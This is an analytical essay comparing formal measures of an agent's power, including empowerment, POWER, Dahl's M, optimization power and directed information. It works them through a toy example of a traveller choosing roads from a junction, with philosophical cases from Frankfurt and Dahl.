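Their example is chess, where both players have the same aim from the first move. Near the end of a game, with few pieces left, a player can often work out a direct route to checkmate. In the opening this is impossible, so good players try to control the centre, which will help them whatever their opponent does. Strong formations in Go have a similar value. A player with a good position has more power than one with a bad position because they could achieve the same goal against a greater variety of replies, not because they could achieve a greater variety of goals.

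What counts as robust depends on the goal and the agent. In another of Levinstein and Rushing's examples, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has enough money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money gives that person more power to catch the plane, but it would do little for someone who wanted to become a monk. A car helps people get to work on time only if they can drive. The president of the United States has enormous control over resources, but holding that office would get in the way of playing professional baseball.

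Suppose the traveller in the junction example has rivals who, at each of the next five steps, have a 10% chance of driving it out of A and into B for good. Its chance of still being in A at the end is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A traveller protected by a strong wall would be certain to stay in A. On the view that holding an outcome is a form of power, the traveller behind the wall has more of that power.

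Heitzig and Potham's rule gives the opposite result, because it gives credit for being in A now, whether or not the traveller can stay. Suppose that the possible goals are reaching A, reaching B and reaching C, at any time. Both travellers have a capability of 1 for A. The one without a wall also has some capability for B, because its rivals may take it there. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2 it scores about 0.13 bits, while the one behind the wall scores 0. Now replace these with the goals of being in each town at the end of the period, without discounting. The traveller behind the wall still scores 0, but the other scores

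log₂ (0.59² + 0.41²) ≈ −0.95 bits.

The measure now assigns more power to the secure traveller, as it should if holding an outcome is a form of power. It does so because it treats the outcome as something the traveller may keep or lose, not because it rewards having arrived.

Someone who thinks power is unused capacity can accept all of this and reply that holding an outcome against challenge is itself a capacity. The champion can beat challengers who have not yet appeared, and the passenger with taxi money can use it if the bus breaks down. Levinstein and Rushing explain the airport example similarly, saying that the more powerful agent keeps options for reaching its goal when something unexpected happens. They also say that a man who could become king of the world but chooses not to has less power than the actual king, because he would find it harder to direct how people use resources.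 So the king's position adds to his power by making it easier for him to do things from now on.

This reply works for the champion, the government and the chess player, who all have to respond to threats, but not for the traveller in the original example, who faces none. Levinstein and Rushing write that, in the limit, goal robust power means getting what one wants "come what may", and the traveller who wants to be in A has reached that limit. Agents are usually secure because of their options, so there is little reason to distinguish security from having options, but in A the traveller has complete security and no options.

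Someone who counts attained goals as power could argue that security is what matters. People keep taxi money in case their bus to the airport breaks down, and a passenger whose bus could not break down would be at least as well placed without the money. This is a good argument about how well placed the passenger is, but a weaker one about power, because the passenger may have nothing to do with the bus's reliability. Similarly, a prisoner who happens to like his cell is certain to get what he wants while the door stays locked, but the people who lock the door make it certain.

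The wall around A raises the same problem. One traveller might have built it, and another might have been born behind it. If neither can leave and nobody can get in, both have the same capabilities and the same security from now on. If the builder has more power, or had more, the difference must lie in what the builder did.

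## The view that power is the control an agent actually exercises

Only a measure that includes the past can distinguish the builder of the wall from the traveller born behind it, or, after checkmate, the winner of a chess game from the loser. People often have the past in mind when they ask about power. For example, a historian who asks who had power over the outcome of a war wants to know whose decisions changed it, not how many other wars the generals could have fought.

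On this view, the traveller exercised power when it took the road from J to A, and its lack of options in A does not change that. Someone can hold this view without committing the exercise fallacy. They can agree with Aristotle that a resting builder is still able to build, and add that an ability matters to other people only when it affects them. For example, a chemist who could poison a town's water but never does leaves the townspeople as they would have been without her.

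However, an ability can affect what other people do even if it is never exercised. Shopkeepers may pay a gangster who has never threatened them because of what they think he could do. A defender of the view can reply that somebody must have exercised power to earn the gangster his reputation. But if he inherited it from his father, the shopkeepers are paying because of what he could do, not because of anything he has done. The view therefore explains who had power over a particular outcome better than it explains whom to fear.

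### The difference an act makes

Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, compares two people who give orders to drivers. One stands on a street corner and commands everyone to drive on the right, which they were going to do anyway. The other is a policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most of it normally goes straight ahead. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because power is the ability to "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". If w is something A might do and x is a possible response by B, the amount of power is

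M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w).

Dahl's example is a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%, so M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative. It is −1 if a son would have stayed at home but goes swimming because his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Dahl admits that people don't ordinarily call this power.

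Dahl confines power to relations between people, but his formula can also be applied to the traveller and where it ends up. If the traveller takes the road from J, its chance of being in A one step later is 1, and if it stays at J the chance is 0, so M is 1. Once it is in A, the chance is 1 whatever it does, so M is 0.

M is 1 at J even if the traveller never takes the road, and the professor has an M of 0.98 over the student before making any threat. The formula therefore measures potential power. It measures exercised power only if we apply it to acts that agents perform, and the main reason to do so concerns evidence.

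Dahl calls an actor's resources, such as a president's veto and patronage, the "base" of power, and says they are inert until somebody exploits them. He thinks that listing these resources helps us compare people's power only because it lets us infer how others would respond. One can go further than Dahl and argue that researchers observe only exercised power. They see an act and what follows it, and have to guess from such cases about unused power.

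The trouble with this argument is that M also includes what would have happened on the same occasion without the act, which nobody observes. Researchers have to estimate that from other occasions, just as they do with unused power. Dahl ran into the problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on votes about foreign policy and taxes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic records of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the senators' own votes instead. Dahl noticed that this would give the top rank to a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. Such a senator has no influence on the Senate, and the Senate has power over him. Similarly, a senator who always copied the most powerful member would rank as high as that member.

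Dahl thought the conceptual problem was easy to solve by counting a chameleon as having done nothing. But a researcher can only do this by watching what senators do before they vote, and Dahl doubted that such observations would often be available. In the junction example, potential power is easier to determine than exercised power. Anyone with a map can see where the traveller could go, but to know whether its choice made a difference, we also need to know where it would have ended up otherwise.

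### Control without alternatives

An agent may also seem to control an outcome that would have happened anyway. The best-known examples come from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to rely on this principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out. The principle also supports the capacity view's explanation of why the traveller is responsible for choosing A.

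Frankfurt begins with a man who decides to do something and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The man would have given in to the threat, but he acts for his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks the threat does not affect the man's responsibility, because it played no part in what he did. A critic could reply that the man was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. In the new version, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide on anything else, Black would make him perform the action, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain if necessary. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, but he seems just as responsible for it as if Black had not been there.

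We can put a gatekeeper like Black at the junction. If the traveller were about to do anything other than take the road to A, the gatekeeper would push it down that road. The traveller wants to be in A and walks there, so the gatekeeper does nothing. Only one place is now reachable from J in one step, so the traveller's empowerment is zero bits. Dahl's M is also zero, because the traveller would have ended up in A whatever it tried to do. But the traveller did the same thing as in the original example, for the same reason. If it exercised control over where it went in that example, it is hard to see why it did not do so here.

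Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, and drawing a conclusion about control takes a further step. In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer (1982) used "control" for something that requires alternatives, and argued that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. Fischer later distinguished two kinds of control. An agent has regulative control if it can both do something and do otherwise. It has guidance control if the action comes from its own way of deciding, and that way of deciding responds suitably to reasons. The traveller with the gatekeeper has guidance control over going to A but lacks regulative control.

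The formal measures of potential power are closer to regulative control, since they depend on which outcomes the agent can choose between. Guidance control better matches exercised power, but it still involves "what if" questions. To find out whether the traveller's decision responds to reasons, we have to ask whether it would have decided differently if, for example, it had heard that A was on fire. This question is about how the traveller decides, so the answer can be yes even though the gatekeeper would have prevented it from going anywhere else.

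Some philosophers doubt that Frankfurt's cases work. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, argues that the cases need a mechanism that could make someone perform an unavoidable action, and that this conflicts with what it is to act. If the gatekeeper pushes the traveller into A, the traveller has not gone there in the relevant sense, so it could have avoided going there. A related objection is that the cases always leave a "flicker" of an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, gives Frankfurt's reply that producing or not producing the sign that triggers the intervention is not itself a morally significant action.

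The formal measures can represent the flicker if the model is detailed enough to treat "in A after walking" and "in A after a push" as different states. Two states are then reachable from J, and the traveller's empowerment is 1 bit rather than zero. But that bit measures the traveller's choice between walking and being pushed, which has little to do with why it is in A.

### How small a target the agent hit

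A formula for exercised power could start from the outcome and ask how unlikely it was. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed a formula of this kind. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved).

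The junction has four possible outcomes. If the traveller reaches A, no other outcome is as good, so it has log₂ (4/1), or 2 bits, of optimization power. If it ends up anywhere else, all four outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached, so it scores log₂ (4/4), or 0. The formula also distinguishes the winner of a chess game from the loser.

Yudkowsky was interested in intelligence, which he describes in the post as efficient optimization across many domains. The economist Robin Hanson commented that it was not yet clear how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was not simply a number of bits of optimization power in some domain. Hanson's comment supports using the formula as a measure of power.

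The score depends on which outcomes we count. If we add the Moon as a fifth outcome that nobody can reach, the traveller in A gets log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If we instead divide A into north and south, and the traveller likes both equally, it gets log₂ (5/2), or about 1.32 bits. The score also depends on how likely the outcomes would have been without the agent. Yudkowsky describes the score as the improbability of the result "in the absence of optimization", and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a default probability distribution over outcomes. If the default is to choose randomly among the four actions, the traveller would have had a one in four chance of reaching A, so it scores 2 bits. If the default is to stay at J, it would have had no chance, so its score is infinite.

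The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much is at stake or how much effort the agent made. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes 1 bit. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads. The system vaporises the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. It too can exert only about 1 bit. Another commenter considered strings of ten million binary digits. Only two of these strings alternate between 0 and 1 throughout, so producing one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Producing a string that plays as a pleasant song scores less, because there are many pleasant songs, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy only to someone who spots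 the pattern at once, and that random guessing would find it less often than a song.

Optimization also adds up over time. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states, only one of which counts as solved, scores 3 bits. If somebody scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, the two results are one of 64 possible pairs, so the total is 6 bits. A commenter who worked through a similar example thought this made sense as a measure of how much optimization the machine had exerted, but not of how powerful the machine was. Like the distance a car has travelled, exercised power can increase but never decrease. The traveller's total is 2 bits when it arrives in A and stays at 2 bits afterwards. By this measure, achieving a goal does not use up power, although the traveller cannot exercise any more in A.

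However, the formula does not depend on how the traveller got there. It gives the same 2 bits if someone carries the traveller to A while it is asleep.

### How much the agent's actions vary

Another way to measure exercised power is to start with empowerment and leave out the maximum. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, did this in order to train artificial assistants that help people without working out what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had already trained assistants to increase people's ability to affect their environment. They estimated this ability from how widely random sequences of actions spread out the final states. Myers and colleagues instead use the actions that people really take. Their measure, effective empowerment, is

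expected value of I(A₀; S⁺ | s₀) + γ I(A₁; S⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(A₂; S⁺ | s₂) + …

Here Aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. Each term is the mutual information between an action and a later state under the person's actual behaviour.

Myers and colleagues give a practical reason for measuring the control a person actually exercises. An assistant can collect examples of what the person does, but not of what they would do under a more powerful policy. Myers and colleagues also think this measure directs help towards the states the person tends to seek. In tests that included the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, their assistants did better than earlier ones.

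A traveller who always takes the road to A has an effective empowerment of zero, for the same reason as a person who always leaves the lamp on. If the traveller chooses among the three roads at random with equal probability, their effective empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they take the road to A 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, it is about 0.57 bits. The score therefore falls as the traveller more reliably goes where they want to go, and a traveller who doesn't care where they go can get the highest score.

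This happens because mutual information is the average value of

log₂ [ P(later state | this action) / P(later state | the agent's usual behaviour) ].

If a traveller always goes to A, both probabilities are 1, and the formula gives zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. It compares what an agent does with what it usually does, so an agent that never departs from its habits scores zero, however much those habits change the world.

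A possible remedy is to consider a range of goals. Myers and colleagues prove that an assistant's effective empowerment objective gives a lower bound on the square of people's average reward when the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people's possible rewards are evenly spread, that people act approximately rationally, and that every state can be reached from the starting state. The last condition holds at J but not in A. The theorem is a reason to train assistants with effective empowerment when the people they help have varied goals, but it does not make the score of zero a good description of what one determined traveller did.

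Directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey described in 1990, is more suitable when an agent reacts to what it sees. People who put up umbrellas when it rains create mutual information between umbrellas and weather, although umbrellas don't affect the weather. Directed information avoids this by asking, at each step, how much the actions so far tell us about the next state that the earlier states did not already tell us:

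I(A → S) = sum over t of I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Once we know that it has been raining, seeing umbrellas doesn't help us predict the next hour's weather, so the umbrellas add nothing to the sum. But a traveller who always takes the road to A still scores zero, because its action never varies. If we don't know its goal and think it equally likely to want A, B or C, its action varies from our point of view, and the directed information is 1.58 bits. The traveller takes the same road in both cases, so the difference in score comes only from how much we know about it.

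### From attainment to capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information to connect empowerment with individual power. Their link between the two is what an onlooker could learn about a person's goal, which they call "goal revelation":

goal revelation = H(goal) − H(goal | course of events).

They prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

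Directed information cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, and the person's actual behaviour is one of the candidates. Empowerment here is defined for people who can react to what they see, and it counts the whole course of events, not only the last state. Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Any gap between them comes from variation in the actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as mistakes and experiments.

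The floor comes from the onlooker who guesses a person's goal by seeing which one comes true. If there are N equally likely goals that exclude one another, and e is 1 minus the average of the capabilities C^ζ, the guess is wrong with a probability of at most e. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a limit on the onlooker's remaining doubt, which gives

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1).

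Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is at least the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero. With two goals, capabilities of 0.9 and ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is about 0.53 bits.

The table gives all four quantities for the traveller over one step, assuming no discounting and an onlooker who thinks the traveller is equally likely to want to end up in A, B or C.

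| | What it measures | At J | In A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | how attainable the possible goals are | 1.58 | 0 |
| Goal revelation | how well events identify the goal | 1.58 | 0 |
| Directed information | how far varying actions show up in events | 1.58 | 0 |
| Empowerment | how far they could show up | 2 | 0 |

At J, empowerment is higher because the traveller could also stay there, which is not one of its possible goals. The other three measures are equal there because the traveller can reach any of the towns and heads straight for the one it wants.

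Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that goal revelation and directed information are equal when a person's goal and the states they observe completely determine their actions. Once we know such a person's goal, their actions generate no directed information. The researchers conclude that maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are "opposite activities", because the first requires randomness, which effective pursuit of a goal tends to eliminate.

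Goal revelation can be high even when people never get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals and an interface that delivers the intended result 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. An onlooker learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal on average. If the connections are swapped, so that anyone who tries for one goal gets the other 90% of the time, the onlooker still learns 0.9 bits, because seeing one result reliably shows that the person wanted the other. But people's chance of attaining their goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from about 0.53 bits to 0.

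Dahl's M does change when the interface is swapped. It is a person's chance of getting a result when they try for it, minus their chance of getting it when they try for the other one. This difference is 0.9 with the working interface and −0.9 with the swapped one, negative as it is for the father whose son goes swimming. Mutual information doesn't show the reversal because it measures how closely two things are related, not in which direction. The example also assumes that people go on using the swapped interface as before. Someone who noticed the swap could reverse their choices and get what they wanted 90% of the time, so they are still able to attain their goals even though their present choices prevent it.

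The other inequalities can also leave large gaps, for example when a person has great influence over things that are irrelevant to all their goals. The paper's simulation estimated the gaps in less contrived cases, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, which were also the possible goals. The person always picked the action most likely to lead to their goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits, and the predicted order held in all 50,000 states.

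Onlookers learned only about a fifth of the roughly 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal. Most of the shortfall, 1.687 bits, arose because actions had unpredictable results, and another 0.138 bits because people with different goals sometimes chose the same action.

The same state scored highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Both figures are far above the 2% expected by chance, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. So the measures often differed on which state was best, but large disagreements were less common. But the simulation's design made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was swapped. The simulation also could not show how directed information differs from goal revelation, because the simulated people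 behaved in a way that makes the two equal.

The paper is a preprint. Its authors disclose that Claude, an AI model, carried out the derivations and drafted the text, and they take full responsibility for the paper. The chain relies on well-established inequalities, and readers can check the worked examples by hand.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a lower bound on goal revelation that researchers could estimate from records of how people use a system, which partly answers Dahl's worry about evidence. The estimate requires knowing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how often they would satisfy a randomly chosen goal by accident. If people with four equally likely goals succeed 80% of the time, and exactly one of the goals comes true on each occasion, these rates are 0.8 and 0.25, and the onlooker learns at least 0.96 bits. The difference between the two rates, 0.55,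 resembles Dahl's M, with pursuing a goal in place of performing an act. But the records have to include what people were trying to do, and the bound can be above zero even if nobody succeeds.

### What these measures leave out

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that none of the quantities in their chain is "the amount of control the human exerted". They are right, for a reason that applies more widely. A person exerts control on a particular occasion, but goal revelation and directed information describe a range of cases in which people want or do different things. Dahl's M and optimization power apply to particular occasions but have other problems. The table compares the measures in three versions of the traveller's arrival in A. For M, the traveller's action is compared with an attempt to stay at J.

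| | M | Optimization power | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always walks to A | 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| It always walks to A, and a gatekeeper would have pushed it there | 0 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Somebody carries it to A asleep | 0 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

If power is the control an agent exercises, a measure of it should credit the traveller when it walks but not when somebody carries it. None of the measures does this in all three cases. M gives no credit when there is a gatekeeper, optimization power credits a sleeping traveller, and directed information gives no credit to a traveller who knows what it wants.

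Directed information would do better if we compared the traveller's action with something other than its usual behaviour. If we compare taking the road with choosing an action at random, the probability of being in A rises from 1/4 to 1, and the logarithm of the ratio is 2 bits. But the result depends on the comparison we choose, and comparing with staying at J makes the ratio infinite. The measure would also have to refer to the traveller's actual goal. Otherwise a traveller who follows a misleading sign to B would get the same 2 bits for reaching it.

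Neither change helps with the gatekeeper, who ensures that every action leads to A. One solution is to hold fixed that the gatekeeper did nothing and ask where the traveller would have been if it had stayed at J. It would still have been at J, so M is 1, as it was without a gatekeeper. For the sleeping traveller, we hold fixed that somebody carried it, and M remains 0. This gives the right result in all three cases, but it needs more information than an MDP normally contains. The transition probabilities at J show that every action leads to A, but not whether the traveller walked there or the gatekeeper pushed it, so a measure of exercised control would also need a model of how each outcome came about.

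## Whether the loss comes from reaching a goal or from being unable to leave it

When the traveller walks from J to A, it both gets what it wants and enters a place it can never leave. If a measure of its power then falls, either could be the cause. We can find out which by redrawing the map so that the traveller gets what it wants and can still leave.

### The loss on the original map

The traveller can reach four places from J and only one from A, so its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0 bits, however many steps we look ahead. A terminal state is sufficient for zero empowerment, as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out, but it isn't necessary. For example, a passenger on a train can't influence which stations it passes, even though the train keeps moving.

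To score a single state by reachability, we can add up how reachable all four places are from it. With γ = 0.9,

total from J: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.7

total from A: 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1.

The 1 in each line counts the place where the traveller already is. Empowerment has no such term, because it counts only the places where the traveller could be n steps later. If the traveller had to leave J immediately, its one-step empowerment there would drop to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, but its total reachability would still be 3.7.

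Total reachability therefore includes a small gain for arriving. When the traveller reaches A, the reachability of A rises from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1, while the combined reachability of the other three places falls by 2.8. A traveller who wanted A but took the road to B by mistake would get the same 0.1 for reaching B, because the gain doesn't depend on where the traveller wanted to go.

### A road back

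Turner and colleagues call a state a "1-cycle" if at least one action keeps the agent there. The traveller wants to be at A and stay there, so A must be a 1-cycle, but it doesn't have to be terminal.

If each town also has a road back to J, and the traveller can stay in a town for as long as it likes, arriving in A still achieves its goal exactly as before. One step later it can be in A or at J, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In two steps it can stay in A, end at J, or go through J to another town. All four places are within reach, so its two-step empowerment is 2 bits, the same as at J.

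| | At J | In A, no road back | In A, with a road back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two-step empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Total reachability, γ = 0.9 | 3.7 | 1 | 3.52 |
| Total reachability, γ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The difference between 3.7 and 3.52 is due to delay, because B and C are now two steps away instead of one. This difference disappears without discounting. Krakovna and colleagues make the same distinction when they measure how hard it is to get back to an earlier state. Their measure counts only irreversible moves unless discounting is applied, in which case it counts reversible ones as well.

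POWER behaves similarly. Turner and colleagues state that if two states can each reach the other in one certain step, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

difference in POWER ≤ (1 − γ)(c − b).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the traveller can lose at most 0.1 by going to A when there is a road back. On the original map, with uniform random rewards, it loses 0.3.

To see why the limit holds, imagine that the traveller in A goes straight back to J and then does whatever would have been best from there. It has lost one step, and POWER's rescaling gives that step a weight of 1 − γ. With uniform random rewards the average reward at J is 0.5, and the POWER of J is 0.8, so

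POWER of A ≥ 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.

The exact figure is about 0.78, because the traveller sometimes does better by staying in A. The limit is much weaker for impatient agents. With γ = 0.1, POWER could differ by as much as 0.9 between J and A, since an agent that barely cares about the future gains little from being able to return.

A traveller can even gain empowerment by reaching its goal. If it starts in A and wants to be at J, its one-step empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2 bits when it arrives. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that states with high empowerment are central, meaning they lie in the middle of a wide range of possible futures. Their example is a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. At the summit, the hiker can choose among many trails. Reaching the goal therefore increases the hiker's empowerment if the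 goal is the summit and reduces it if the goal is a hut at the bottom of a trail.

None of these calculations uses the traveller's goal of being in A. On both maps, B and C score the same as A, even though a traveller who ends up in B has failed. The scores depend on whether the traveller can leave and, if we use discounting or a short horizon, on how long it would take to get elsewhere.

### How far ahead to look

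If there is a road back, the traveller in A has lost a bit of empowerment looking one step ahead, but none looking two steps ahead. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, which ignores how patient the agent is. One of their examples is a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon gets longer.

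We can produce the same effect at the junction by keeping the roads back but forcing the traveller to move at every step. From J, it will be in a town of its choice after an odd number of steps and back at J after an even number. From A, it is the other way round. Its empowerment is therefore

odd number of steps: 1.58 bits at J, 0 bits in A

even number of steps: 0 bits at J, 1.58 bits in A.

If we look three steps ahead, the traveller loses all its empowerment by reaching A, but if we look four steps ahead, it has none until it reaches A. Neither is a sensible judgement of the journey. POWER avoids the problem because it combines all future steps. With γ = 0.9 and uniform random rewards, POWER is about 0.63 at J and 0.62 in A, and the difference approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

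Empowerment can avoid the problem too. Ji and colleagues define a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions, and the outcome is its state at a random time. After each step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, so we no longer need to choose a number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and the traveller again free to stay put, empowerment is about 1.63 bits at J. In A it is 0 bits without a road back and 1.42 bits with one, so most of the loss still comes from being unable to leave.

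Turner and colleagues also describe two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, even though one gives the agent more control over the future. In a version of their example, a traveller has lunch at one of two inns and then settles permanently in one of two villages. On the first map, each inn has a road to a different village, while on the second, both inns have roads to both villages. At the start, the traveller has 1 bit of empowerment on either map, because they can choose between two inns one step ahead and between two villages at any later time. But they can choose their inn and their village independently only on the second map.

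A traveller who wants to eat at a particular inn gives up one of the villages by going there on the first map, but gives up neither on the second. The traveller's empowerment at the start is the same on both maps, so we cannot tell from it whether going to the inn will mean giving up a village. Empowerment differs only at the inn, where it is 0 bits on the first map and 1 bit on the second. POWER already differs slightly at the start, at about 0.65 on the first map and 0.67 on the second, with γ = 0.9 and uniform random rewards.

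Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring an agent's influence over whole sequences of states could repair empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure it this way, and in a deterministic world their version is the logarithm of the number of courses events could take. The traveller choosing an inn has two possible courses on the first map (1 bit) and four on the second (2 bits).

At the junction with roads back, arriving in A still reduces the traveller's power somewhat under this version. Over two steps, the traveller has ten possible courses from J and six from A, or 3.32 and 2.58 bits. Over longer periods the difference settles at about 0.79 bits, while both totals grow by about 1.45 bits per step. The traveller always has fewer possible courses from A than from J, but over a long period the difference in bits is a tiny part of the total.

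### Goals about the past

A road back lets the traveller leave A, but if the goal is to be in A, leaving means no longer achieving it. If the goal is instead to have visited A, the traveller can go back to J, or on to B, and the goal remains achieved.

The original model cannot express this goal, because J is the same state whether or not the traveller has been to A. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that such goals, like "eat an apple after finishing the coffee", become ordinary sets of states once each state includes the history that led to it.

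The junction example only needs an added mark that shows whether the traveller has visited A. The reward is 1 in every marked state and 0 in all others. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 9 at J before the visit and 10 afterwards, wherever the traveller goes next. A traveller who wants to be in A also gets a value of 10 on arrival, but only by staying there.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deal with these goals by asking when they become certain. The "certificate time" of a goal is the first step at which what has happened so far guarantees that the goal is satisfied. They consider a fixed period of T steps. If the traveller sets out at once, the certificate time of "visit A" is 1, because nothing it does later can undo the visit. The certificate time of "never visit B" is T. A person's capability for a goal is then

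capability = expected value of γ^τ,

where τ is the certificate time and courses of events that fail to satisfy the goal contribute zero.

We can use this to recalculate the traveller's individual power. Let there be four possible goals, to have been at J, in A, in B and in C, with γ = 0.9, ζ = 2 and plenty of time to finish the trip. If the towns have roads back, the traveller's score changes as follows:

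| Stage of the journey | Sum of squared capabilities | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| At J, before setting out | 3.43 | 1.78 bits |
| In A | 3.31 | 1.73 bits |
| Back at J | 3.62 | 1.86 bits |
| After visiting all three towns | 4 | 2 bits |

The score falls slightly in A, because B and C are further away, but overall it rises as the traveller completes its goals. With no roads back, the score would fall from 1.78 bits to 1 bit in A, because the traveller would have attained two goals and lost its chance of the others. So with these goals, too, the large loss comes from being unable to leave. But because attained goals stay attained, the traveller would keep its final 2 bits even if all the roads then disappeared.

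Adding history to the states also makes visiting A irreversible, even when there is a road back, because nothing can remove the traveller's mark. Before the visit, a traveller at J can reach seven states in three steps, four with the mark and three without it, so its empowerment is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. In A it can reach only the four marked states, so its empowerment is 2 bits. It has lost 0.81 bits because it can no longer reach the three states in which it has never been to A.

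If each state recorded the traveller's full history, no state could occur twice and every step would be irreversible, even one that achieved nothing. We could then learn very little from a fall in empowerment about whether the traveller had lost any option that matters. A researcher can avoid this problem by using the mark to define the goals but counting only places when measuring empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham handle histories differently in an appendix, where they look for a way to avoid choosing a separate list of goals. When more than one route leads to the same state, they suggest treating every finite course of events that starts from the present state as a possible goal. Earlier visits therefore do not count, so a traveller who has been to A and come back scores the same as one who has never left J, as on the capacity view.

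Heitzig and Potham's main framework excludes maps with loops, but their formula for these goals can still be applied to one. With γ = 0.5 and ζ = 2, it gives the traveller 2 bits at J and about 1.42 bits in A if there are roads back. Without those roads, it gives 1.22 bits at J and 0 bits in A. With γ = 0.9 and roads back, the number of possible courses grows faster than discounting reduces their value, so the score is infinite. A designer using this version on a map with loops would need to limit the period or choose a lower γ.

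### When the goal requires closing options

In practice, people often cannot get what they want and keep the ability to undo it. The cook in Krakovna and colleagues' example can't make an omelette and keep the eggs whole. A town council that builds a bridge can't spend the same money on a school. With marriages and treaties, closing some options may be part of the goal. A government may want a treaty because it makes it hard for the other side to change its mind. If either side could drop the treaty without notice, it might not be safe to disband an army.

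This is a good objection to relying too much on the example with roads back. If many important goals require irreversible acts, then measures of potential power will often fall when people achieve them, and it will matter little that a goal can in principle be achieved without that loss. Turner and colleagues also think that where actions are irreversible, agents reasonably often face a choice between separate sets of final outcomes.

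But the objection is about how often completion and irreversibility occur together, which doesn't settle which of them lowers the score. A council that spends its budget on a useless bridge has given up as many alternatives as one that spends it on a useful bridge. A government that signs a treaty under threat may bind itself as tightly as one that wanted to sign. In each pair, only one got what it wanted, but a measure that counts remaining options gives both the same score.

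Certificate times show how being unable to leave can help an agent complete a goal. Suppose the traveller wants to be in A at the end of five steps. Arriving after one step guarantees this if there is no road back, but not if there is one, because the traveller might still leave.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' definition does not reflect this difference. It requires every sequence of states that begins in the same way to satisfy the goal, including sequences that the map makes impossible, so the certificate time is 5 in both cases. They acknowledge that the certificate could come earlier if only possible sequences counted. With γ = 0.9, the traveller's capability at J is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, under their definition. If only possible sequences count and there is no road back, it is 0.9.

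In the second calculation, the lack of a road back increases the traveller's capability for this goal, because it makes success certain sooner. The same is true of people who marry or sign treaties because they want something to last. They may give up options on purpose so that they can be sure now of something that would otherwise stay uncertain until later. A measure of potential power counts the options they gave up but not the certainty they gained.

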